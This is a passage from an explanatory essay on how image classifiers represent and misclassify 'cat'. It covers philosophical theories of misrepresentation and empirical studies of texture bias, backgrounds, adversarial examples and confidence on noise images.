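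In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen discuss how to apply this to neural networks. Wentworth suggests that training may have optimised a pattern of activation to occur exactly when horses are present. The pattern would then represent horses even if the optimisation was imperfect and cows sometimes set it off. To find out what a state represents, a researcher would have to study both what it does now and what training selected it for. Wentworth doesn't commit to this theory, but he thinks it at least addresses misrepresentation.

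On this view, classifying the raccoon as a cat is an error, and the response to noise is a by-product of training, as the heart's thump is a by-product of pumping blood. Training differs from natural selection because it calculates which change to the weights would lower the loss instead of breeding rival networks. But several philosophers already accept that learning can also create functions.

It is hard to say which function training gave the state. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Millikan looks at the system that uses the frog's visual signal to catch food. That system succeeded in the past because the signal matched the presence of food, so she takes the signal to mean "frog food". Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system can respond to. A frog's eye can't detect nutritional value, so evolution can't have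 selected it for doing so, and she takes the signal to mean something like "small, dark, moving thing".

On Neander's approach, the "cat" state would represent the visible features that training made the network sensitive to. The network then makes no error when it responds "cat" to a raccoon that has those features. If the features are whiskers and ears, responding "cat" to the noise image is an error because the image shows neither. If they are only a certain mixture of contrasts and textures, the response is correct for any noise that contains that mixture.

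Millikan's approach raises the question of what uses the classifier's output. During training, only the loss calculation does, and it counts any match with the label as a success, even when the label is wrong, as with the mislabelled tiger. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper on language models, similarly argues that fine-tuning, a later stage of training, directs a model's representations towards human beliefs as expressed in text and annotations. If the same holds for image classifiers, the "tiger cat" state represents what annotators took to be a tiger cat.

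After training, the output may have a different use, such as controlling a cat flap. The flap is meant to open only for a living cat, so opening for a raccoon or a photograph of a cat is an error. In software that sorts photo albums, labeling the same photograph "cat" would be correct. The output's content would differ between the two products even though the weights are the same.

Most versions of teleosemantics also imply that the chance copy means nothing, however well it sorts photographs. Many people find the parallel claim about Swampman hard to believe, since he would talk and act exactly like Davidson. Millikan and Neander reply that this intuition is mistaken, like the idea, natural in 1700, that there could be water that is not H2O. Nicholas Shea holds that Swampman has no settled content at first but gains it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. Landau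 and Keren apply this view to AI. The chance copy might gain content in a similar way if people kept it because it sorted their photographs well.

### Content that depends on future learning

Buckner's theory bases a state's content on its future rather than its past. The content is whatever property error-correcting learning would tend to make the state indicate better, if learning changes the state at all. His three-year-old daughter, for example, saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past doesn't show that she meant only cats. But children who make this mistake reliably learn the difference, so Buckner concludes that she already meant "cat" and was wrong about the tiger.

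This kind of learning relies on the learner's own predictions. A learner that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it has evidence of its mistake without being told. It can then adjust, for example by giving more weight to quacking. A network that learned this way might discover that some "tiger cats" are far larger than others and behave differently. Its later learning could show that classifying a tiger as a "tiger cat" was an error, even though the training label supported that answer. A copy of the network that arose by chance, with the same ability to learn, would have content despite having no past.

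Ordinary classifiers don't learn like this. Buckner sets aside networks trained on supplied answers, because whoever supplies the answers does what a theory of content is supposed to explain. A frozen classifier doesn't learn at all once training ends. Buckner cites Fodor's remark that a person who swats at something that only looks like a fly can recover from the mistake, while a frog will go on snapping at pellets forever. He allows that frogs may have simpler kinds of content, but not the kind that would make snapping at a pellet an error, a view he sums up as "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". A classifier that keeps labeling the same noise image "cat" is in the same position as the frog.

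### Meaning fixed by labelled examples

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that content depends largely on a system's connections to its surroundings and to the people who use it, a view philosophers call externalism. They therefore think researchers who look for content inside a network are looking in the wrong place, and compare this to examining the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable.

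Cappelen and Dever base their account on Saul Kripke's theory of names. A speaker can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him, because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to the occasion when Feynman received it. Cappelen and Dever propose that training on hand-labelled examples plays the role of the naming for an AI system. On this view, a program that rates borrowers means "high risk" because its training scored it against examples that people had marked as high risk, and a classifier would mean "cat" because its training scored it against photographs that people had marked as cats. Classifying the raccoon or the noise as a cat would then be an error, whatever the network's internal features are. The training set wouldn't need to include noise, just as parents who name a baby don't have to list everyone who is not that baby.

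Mislabelled examples make the meaning harder to determine. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer who mistakenly marks three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The program's output might then mean "high risk", or it might mean "high risk or one of A, B and C". They consider two rules, one that assigns the property the examples with a given label actually share and one that assigns the property the labeller intended.

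The images in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class fit the description "cat-like animal, usually with markings" better than they fit any one kind of cat. To apply the rule based on intention, we have to decide whether to count the intention of whoever wrote the class definition or that of the workers who approved pictures of tigers. Where such choices arise, Cappelen and Dever favour the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge, so the content depends partly on the users' needs.

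### Errors by the users' standard

A simpler view is that a classifier errs only by the standard of the people who use it. Petersen suggests that the raccoon case counts as a misrepresentation only because people want the classifier to pick out real cats. He compares it to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only through the people who read it. Duede (2023) offers some support in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, where he argues that a network's inputs and outputs represent something because people take them to denote it. He finds no good evidence that the individual parts inside the network represent particular aspects of the world.

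This view fits how people measure accuracy. If users want cats, the network is wrong to call the raccoon, the noise or the tiger a "cat", however the tiger was labeled in training. Once somebody uses the chance copy, it is right and wrong about the same images as the original.

The objection is that the standard belongs to the users, not the network. An artist who wanted static that scores highly for "cat" could count the noise image as a success, even though the network is the same. The users' standard doesn't settle whether the network itself mistakes the noise for a cat. That is a serious gap in a theory of minds, but it may not matter for a tool. A map with a misplaced road is wrong by its readers' standard, and few people think it must also be wrong by a standard of its own.

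| Theory | Raccoon | Tiger labelled "tiger cat" | Noise image | Chance copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator theory | Error, if the function is to indicate cats | Not an error | Error, if the function is to indicate cats | No content |
| Asymmetric dependence | Error, unless the content is a pixel pattern | Not an error | Depends on which change one imagines | Same content as the original |
| Teleosemantics | Depends on the function | Not an error by the loss calculation | Depends on the function | Usually no content |
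| Forward-looking theory | Error only if the network can learn from it | Error only if the network can learn from it | Error only if the network can learn from it | Content if it can learn |
| Cappelen and Dever's externalism | Error | Depends on the rule for mislabelled examples | Error | No content from training |
| Users' standard | Error | Error, if users want only cats | Error | Same standard as the original |

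### Whether training can settle the noise case

Ordinary training sets contain no images of random noise. The targets "cat" and "cat or random noise" therefore assign the same label to every training image, so the loss and the changes to the weights are the same whichever target is used.

A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue raised the same problem about the cow at night. If none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against mistaking one for a horse. The commenter added that evolution had favoured the response to this particular cow just as much as the response to any particular horse, since both are side effects of responses that were useful in the past.

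The point about particular horses matters for classifiers too, because a cat photograph taken this morning was not in the training set either. If a state had no settled meaning for images outside the training set, "cat" would have no settled meaning for any new cat. A theory needs a reason to extend the meaning from the training cats to new cats but not to noise.

Simplicity is one possible reason for the network to mean "cat" rather than "cat or such noise". Cappelen and Dever discuss a rule under which a system means the simplest property that gives a reliably low loss. "Cat" is simpler in English, but simplicity depends on the terms available. In the earlier classifier with two features, two inequalities describe the whole "cat" region, including the noise, while no formula in those features describes the biological species.

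Manolo Martínez's proposal about the frog may offer a better reason. He suggests that the frog's signal refers to the natural kind that explains why certain properties usually occur together. Cats explain why whiskers, fur and pointed ears occur together in photographs, including new ones, but they don't explain any pattern in random noise. Labelling noise "cat" would therefore be an error even if the training data contained no noise, but the preference for natural kinds comes from the theory, not from the loss.

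The commenter suggested using future selection instead. On this view, if a friend points out the cow's horns and the person stops making the mistake, the earlier response was a malfunction. For a classifier, this would make today's errors depend on what engineers do later. If an engineer later retrained only one of two identical classifiers, that one might have been wrong about the noise and the other not.

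If the training set included raccoons under their own label, training lowered the "cat" logit on those photographs, so it does constrain the network's output for a raccoon. If the labels were only "cat", "dog" and "car", and no photograph showed a raccoon, training constrains the output for a raccoon no more than the output for noise.

The noise image may also be a case of what Mendelovici (2016) calls reliable misrepresentation, or getting things wrong in the same way every time. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, she argues that theories that tie content to what a state tracks can't allow for certain kinds of it, and that this counts against them. Marc Artiga agrees that teleosemantics can't account for the clearest cases but doesn't see this as a problem.

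### What correlations miss

Wentworth and Petersen mainly criticize interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network represent. Wentworth says that most of its methods rely on correlations. A researcher might look for a direction that is active when, and only when, a horse is present. But if the network sometimes mistakes cows at night for horses, its real "horse" direction will fail this test. The direction will appear polysemantic, as if it meant both "horse" and "cow at night", when it means only "horse" and is sometimes wrong.

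If a unit responds to cats and to some raccoons, it may mean "cat" and sometimes be wrong, or it may mean "cat or raccoon". Testing it on more photographs would measure more precisely how often it responds to each animal, but wouldn't show which it means. Landau and Keren similarly argue that studies comparing the activations of different AI models can show that two models organise their inputs alike, but not what either model's states mean.

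Another commenter on the dialogue pointed out that the measuring tool might be at fault. A sparse autoencoder's "cat" feature could respond to raccoons because of how researchers trained the autoencoder, while the network's own cat detector does not. Even if that detector makes errors, later layers might correct them.

A further comment disputes that individual parts have functions of their own. A network could recognise objects perfectly with parts that each respond to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Training rewards the final output, so it need not give any single part the function of detecting cats. This is a problem for applying teleosemantics to units and directions, but less of a problem for applying it to the output.

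### A state is wrong if it leads to bad predictions

One commenter rejected functions altogether, arguing that taking a cow for a horse is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight will reveal. By this test, someone who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. If they had instead expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, they would not have been wrong, and their state may really have meant "horse or cow at night". The test doesn't depend on evolutionary history or an outside interpreter.

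An ordinary classifier outputs its probabilities and stops. It doesn't go on to predict how the animal would look from behind or whether it would purr. If only such further predictions can count as mistakes, the classifier is never mistaken, even when it labels a raccoon "cat".

The network's answer could count as a prediction of the label a photograph carries, since training rewards it for predicting this correctly. On that reading, "tiger cat" is a correct prediction for the mislabelled tiger, and the network is wrong about the raccoon if annotators would call it something else. For the noise image, the network is predicting what label it would carry if it were in the labelled collection, but the usual way of gathering photographs would never have put it there. An experimenter could ask annotators whether the static shows a cat, and they would presumably say no, but that would test the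 network on a question its training never included.

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that neural networks have "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. On the modest account he adopts, having a concept involves being able to combine it with others and to use it when the thing is absent. The proxies are parts of the network that perform some of a concept's functions but fail in ways that show they are only substitutes. Labelling static "cat" with high confidence looks like a failure of this kind.

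The commenter's test could draw on more evidence if the network also used its "cat" state to make predictions about the image. Suppose a network received half of a picture, entered its "cat" state and predicted whiskers in the hidden half. If the hidden half contained only static, the prediction would be wrong, whatever the network's users wanted from it.

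## How a classifier's evidence for "cat" differs from a person's

An image classifier's only evidence that a picture shows a cat is the pixels. People go by looks too, but their beliefs about what cats are can override appearances.

### The human concept

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. Rosch proposed that this is because people compare things with a prototype, a summary of the features that members of the category usually have. A tabby is closer to most people's prototype of a cat than a hairless sphynx is.

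After neural collapse, a classifier also compares images with typical examples, its class centres. But its confidence doesn't necessarily fall as images become less typical. For example, the two-feature classifier was slightly more confident about the unfamiliar image than about the cat photograph.

Another psychologist, Frank Keil, told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered until it looked and smelled like a skunk. The youngest children tended to say it was now a skunk, while most of the older ones said it was still a raccoon. When the story was about a coffee pot remade into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted the change. The older children seemed to believe that an animal has a hidden nature that surface changes can't affect, a belief psychologists call essentialism.

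In *It Ain't Necessarily So* (1962), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that cats have always been robots controlled from Mars. He thought people would conclude that cats are robots, not that cats never existed. On his view, "cat" refers to the things people have been calling cats, whatever they turn out to be. So a robot built tomorrow to look exactly like a cat would not be a cat, unless cats turn out to be robots too.

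Ordinary speakers may be less consistent than this suggests. In *Essentialism, word use, and concepts* (1996), Braisby, Franks and Hampton found that people's answers to similar stories didn't follow the essentialist pattern. A hidden nature may therefore be one of several things people consider, but most adults don't judge by appearance alone.

### Cats and pictures of cats

A classifier receives only pictures, so the answer to "Is this a cat?" can differ from the answer to "Is this a picture of a cat?"

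| Thing | Is it a cat? | Does an image of it count as a picture of a cat? |
|---|---|---|
| Toy cat | No | Loosely: it is a picture of a toy in the shape of a cat |
| Drawing of a cat | No | Yes |
| Shaved cat | Yes | Yes, even if some people fail to recognise it |

A training label describes the picture, so "cat" can be a correct label for the toy, as it was for Volkov and colleagues. A person who gives the same label still knows that the toy doesn't need feeding. A person who knows the shaved cat's history will call it a cat whatever it looks like, but a classifier has no access to that history.

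A fair comparison should therefore ask both people and classifiers what a picture shows. Buckner (2021) warns that comparisons between people and machines often exaggerate human abilities. He estimates, for example, that an infant's ten minutes with a new toy could count as tens of thousands of training examples, even though it may seem like a single encounter. The infant sees the toy from many angles, and its brain may replay the experience during sleep. A person who has watched cats stretch, turn and walk behind furniture has learned from different evidence than a network trained on still photographs.

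### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

The best-known comparison of this kind is between an object's shape and its texture (a repeated surface pattern such as fur). In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters all over an image. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph 71.1% for "tabby", but gave the combined image 63.9% for "Indian elephant", with no kind of cat among its top three labels.

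People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise to limit further visual processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and 42.9% for AlexNet. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, which were common because some images were hard to recognise.

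The training images may explain part of the difference. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that could use only small patches of an image and could not relate distant patches to each other. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network's top five guesses still included the correct ImageNet label 70.0% of the time. Training on ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn what a whole cat looks like.

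To make texture less useful, the team repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Even after training on the repainted images, the patch network had a top-five accuracy of only 10.0% on them. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape 81% of the time in the conflict test, up from 22%, so the reliance on texture is not built into the network's design. It was also more accurate on images with most kinds of distortion, though not blurring. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a network trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs reached 76.7%.

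### The 2025 challenge

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that images of the elephant-skin type also carry over colours and pieces of outline from the texture picture. The texture usually fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more of the image. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

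Their own test removes one kind of evidence at a time instead of setting two kinds against each other. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a paw, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that mostly preserves edges.
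- To remove colour, they converted the image to grey.

Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of category names. The table gives the accuracy on altered images as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals. The vision transformer is a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image directly, and the CLIP model learned from pictures paired with text.

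| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

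The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when the pieces were about 37 pixels wide, although each piece kept its texture. A network that relied on texture alone would have lost much less. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

Comparing the columns is risky, however, because the alterations differ in strength. The researchers found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference may explain some of the gap between 79.5% and 27.6%. Shuffling also creates new edges where pieces meet. Comparing the rows is safer because the people and models all saw the same images. In that comparison, the basic ResNet-50 is much further from people than CLIP is.

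The two studies' findings are more alike than their titles suggest. In both, the older networks depend more than people do on what is in small areas of the image, and different training reduces this. Modern training more than doubles ResNet-50's score when local shape is disrupted, even though the network's design is the same in both rows of the table. But EfficientNet, a newer network, did not improve and kept only 24.0%.

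The evidence a classifier uses also depends on its training pictures. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite images, where a class may be a type of field or a residential area, smoothing the texture hurt performance much more. Networks trained on medical images often depended heavily on colour.

CLIP's results suggest that learning from text leads a model to use evidence more like a person's, though CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other models. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues as evidence that vision-language models, which process both images and text, use shape in a more human-like way. Their own test didn't include models that answer in free text, such as GPT-5.4.

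### Backgrounds

Some of a classifier's evidence for "cat" may be in the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained only on backgrounds labelled about 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

That shows backgrounds contain information, but not that ordinary classifiers use it. To test whether they do, Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on a large set of photographs from the nine classes was right 89.9% of the time when the new background came from the same class as the object, and 75.6% when it came from a random class. Since both versions involved cutting and pasting, the 14-point difference comes from the background's content. The difference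 was 6 points for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, and they could not explain why it depended less on backgrounds.

The effect is larger if someone picks the background to fool the classifier. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier give the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, found by trying many backgrounds on each object, so it doesn't mean 87.5% of unusual photographs would fool the classifier. But a single background from an insect photograph could make it label up to 52% of other objects "insect".

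People also use surroundings to recognise things, so some reliance on them is reasonable. An animal on a sofa is more likely to be a cat than a shark. But it becomes a problem when a classifier gives the sofa more weight than the animal. Training on objects with random backgrounds reduced this problem, but also lowered accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs. More accurate networks were generally less easily misled by backgrounds, even though they could extract more information from them.

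### Correct labels from scattered pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, removed most of each CIFAR-10 image, object and background alike. A program repeatedly blanked out the pixels that mattered least to the network's confidence in its answer, until only about 51 of the image's 1,024 pixels (5%) remained.

To a person, the resulting images look like a few coloured dots. A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of them correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full photographs, and was slightly more confident on average about the dots. Four people who tried to label a sample of the dot images got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which means finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing a person would recognise.

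The researchers then trained new networks on the dots alone, and these reached about 95% accuracy on dots from new photographs. This suggests that the dots carry real information about the classes. But the search may also have added information, because it keeps the pixels that best support the first network's answer. The choice of pixels therefore partly encodes that answer, and a new network could learn the code. Other networks, trained on full photographs, got only 26% to 29% right when given the dots selected for one ResNet18.

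Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each image's pixels were right 50% to 54% of the time. Random pixels therefore contain a good deal of information about the label, though far less than the 95% result suggests.

On ImageNet, the pixels that were enough for 90% confidence were often near the edges of the photograph. In a photograph of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light they were in the sky. An Inception v3 network trained on a selected 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% when trained on full images. The search could have leaked information here too, but the positions of the pixels fit what Xiao and colleagues found about backgrounds.

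### Fragile but useful patterns

Carter and colleagues left the remaining pixels unchanged, whereas adversarial examples depend on altered pixels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of the resulting errors are not simple malfunctions, because the changes alter patterns that do help to predict labels.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, let y be +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

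$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees with the label after the most damaging small change δ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test for every γ is non-robust. The numbers below are made up.

| Feature | Average agreement with label | Largest reduction from a small change | Agreement in the worst case |
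|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Faint pixel pattern | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

A classifier trained in the ordinary way learns to use both features, because both lower the loss. An attacker can then change the pixel pattern to favour "dog" while the ears still look like a cat's. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares the classifier to a program that passes all its tests but doesn't behave as people wanted, and blames the tests for not requiring that behaviour.

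Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on images that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They gave each training photograph a new target label. A photograph of a dog might get "cat".
3. They changed the photograph very slightly, until the classifier gave it the target label. To a person it still showed a dog.
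4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs with their target labels.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The target labels were random in one version and fixed for each class in the other, where all dogs might become "cat" and all cats "frog".

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
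| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed targets is the stricter test. A network that learned from what people can see would call every real dog a "cat". Yet the new network classified 43.7% of the real photographs correctly, more than four times the rate for guessing. It must have learned from the tiny changes, and the patterns it learned from them must also appear in ordinary photographs.

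### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the tiny changes also contained faint traces of patterns people can see. He estimated that these could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% in the random version. This doesn't undermine the version with fixed targets, because the visible patterns there favour the wrong label and small changes can't reverse them (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019, *Discussion and Author Responses*).

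Another critic, Eric Wallace, argued that the new network was learning indirectly from the correct labels, through the first network, which was trained on them. Engstrom and colleagues accept that information passes between the networks, but reply that this supports their view. If the changes had contained only the first network's mistakes, they argue, the new network would have done badly on real photographs.

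Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples can also be malfunctions. He searched for small changes that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes made in the usual way. When he repeated the training experiment with these changes, the new network labeled 2.5% of real photographs correctly. It gave 75.9% of them the shifted label because it had learned the visible pattern instead.

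Engstrom and colleagues agree that both kinds exist. They had claimed only that useful patterns cause some adversarial examples, so fixing a network's malfunctions would not remove them all. They think the usual changes often fool several networks at once because the networks have learned similar patterns, and Nakkiran's result also fits that explanation.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful the fragile patterns are. They made one set of images containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set by four methods, three of which don't use labels (in one, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image). For every method, the robust images from CIFAR-10 gave at least 79.1% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary images. The non-robust images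 did well when training used labels, but in the worst case gave only 30.7%.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. Both sets of images came from networks trained with labels, which could give that kind of training an advantage, but the robust images still worked with all four methods.

### Artefacts or patterns people cannot see

Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that some of these patterns may be artefacts, a third possibility besides useful signals and random noise. Artefacts are regular by-products of processing an image. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, indicates where the light source is, but the scene itself contains no flare. Similarly, a network's processing might turn striped fur into an internal pattern that predicts "cat" without matching anything on the animal.

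Alternatively, the pattern could be real but invisible to people. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, and can see striking differences in plumage that looks plain to us. Buckner argues that our failure to see a pattern therefore doesn't show that it is an artefact.

He connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. The evidence fits both descriptions, so something else must explain why people expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike. A network has no such history and may extend its labels to new images in ways that seem as odd to us as "grue".

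Buckner suggests that, to tell artefacts from real patterns, researchers could trace which design choices produce a pattern, check whether very different methods also find it, or test whether they can use it to control something in the world. His example is a forest where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura. The aura perfectly predicted the forest, but treating it would not have changed the trees.

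The study by Li and colleagues is close to the check with different methods, and it is evidence that the non-robust features they tested are not real patterns. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only some methods might be able to detect a real pattern.

Buckner acknowledges that one difficulty with his account is that people's purposes determine whether something is an artefact. A film director might add lens flares deliberately. Similarly, a compression mark that camera software tends to leave around whiskers might be useful to someone sorting photographs but useless to a zoologist.

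He also takes "non-robust" to mean that people can't make sense of the feature, but the formal definition requires only that a small change to the image can reverse it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. The pieces look meaningless on their own but occur together with things people recognise. If so, some of the fragile evidence comes from real patterns that people also see.

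### Training against small changes

Adversarial training aims to stop a network from relying on fragile patterns. For each training photograph, a program searches for the small change that raises the loss most. The network then trains on the altered photograph with the original label. The goal is to find the weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst change:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta}\; L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

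In the made-up example, a network that adds the two features together has an average agreement of 1.1 with the label, but this falls to 0 when one small change reduces both features as much as it can. A network that uses only the ears averages 0.8 and still has 0.7 in the worst case. Adversarial training favours the ears, so the network loses the 0.3 that the pixel pattern contributed on ordinary photographs.

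Ilyas and colleagues also built training images from the features of an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these images without adversarial training resisted small attacks much better than usual. According to Li and colleagues, such images have distinguishable edges and meaningful combinations of colours, while images built from non-robust features look like noise. They also found that the resistance weakened under stronger attacks and largely disappeared with training methods that don't use labels.

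Adversarial training can substantially reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues reported that an adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the adversarially trained network was still right 45.8% of the time and the ordinary one 3.5%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used far more computing power and reached about 94% on unaltered images and 74% under attack. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple case where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the loss is not inevitable in principle, although only adversarial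 training finds that classifier.

Even after adversarial training, a network's evidence differs from a person's in other ways. Carter and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network and found that it, too, could classify images with high confidence from scattered pixels. Adversarial training covers only images very close to the training photographs, and a photograph with 95% of its pixels blanked out is far from all of them.

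## Why noise and nearly blank images can be classified as cats

Every random noise image falls in some decision region, so a classifier always gives it a label. In published tests, the confidence in that label ranges from under 10% to over 90%. People who search for high-scoring images often reach 99% confidence, even with images that are almost entirely black or almost entirely white.

### Random noise with no search

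*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2019) reports a test of Inception-v4, a classifier trained on ImageNet, on 100 random noise images. "Kite", the bird of prey, had the highest average probability, at 8.4%. "Envelope" had 3.1%, and the top five labels together had 19.6%. An even spread over 1,000 labels would give any five a total of 0.5%, so the network favoured some labels, but with low confidence.

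*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) found much higher confidence in networks trained on small images. The researchers made half their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by choosing every pixel value at random. They then blurred each image and stretched its contrast back to the full range, which turned the static into soft blotches.

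| Training images | Labels | Average confidence on real images | Average confidence on smoothed noise | Noise accepted by a cut-off that keeps 95% of real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 99.1% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | 98.0% | 72.0% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 92.8% |

A confidence cut-off works perfectly for the digit network. For the CIFAR-10 network, which has a "cat" label, a cut-off that keeps most photographs also lets through most of the noise.

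Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested noise without smoothing. They called such inputs "rubbish class examples" because a person would put them in none of the classes. They counted an error whenever the network gave any class a probability above 50%. Their CIFAR-10 network made this error on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%.

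The network called 49.7% of these images "frog" and none of them "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". It must therefore have called the rest "bird", "cat", "deer" or "dog", though the paper doesn't give the split.

### Why the results differ so much

The number of labels can account for much of the gap between 8.4% and 82.5%. Suppose the top logit is 3.75 above all the others, which are equal. With ten labels, softmax gives the top label 82.5%. With 1,000 labels, the same lead gives it only 4.1%, because each of the other 999 labels takes a small share. Under the same assumption, Inception-v4's 8.4% for "kite" corresponds to a lead of about 4.5, which is larger than the CIFAR-10 network's 3.75. Low confidence from a classifier with many labels therefore doesn't show that it responds weakly to noise.

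The number of labels can't be the only cause, since the three networks with ten labels ranged from 46% to 83%. The network's design also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a digit network with two different last layers. With softmax, it made errors on 98.35% of noise images. With a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, the error rate fell to 68%.

The kind of noise matters too. Goodfellow and colleagues drew their noise values from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. If their digit network took pixel values between 0 and 1, as in their other tests on digits, about two thirds of the noise values fell outside the range of real images. This may be one reason their digit network was much more confident than the one Hein and colleagues tested.

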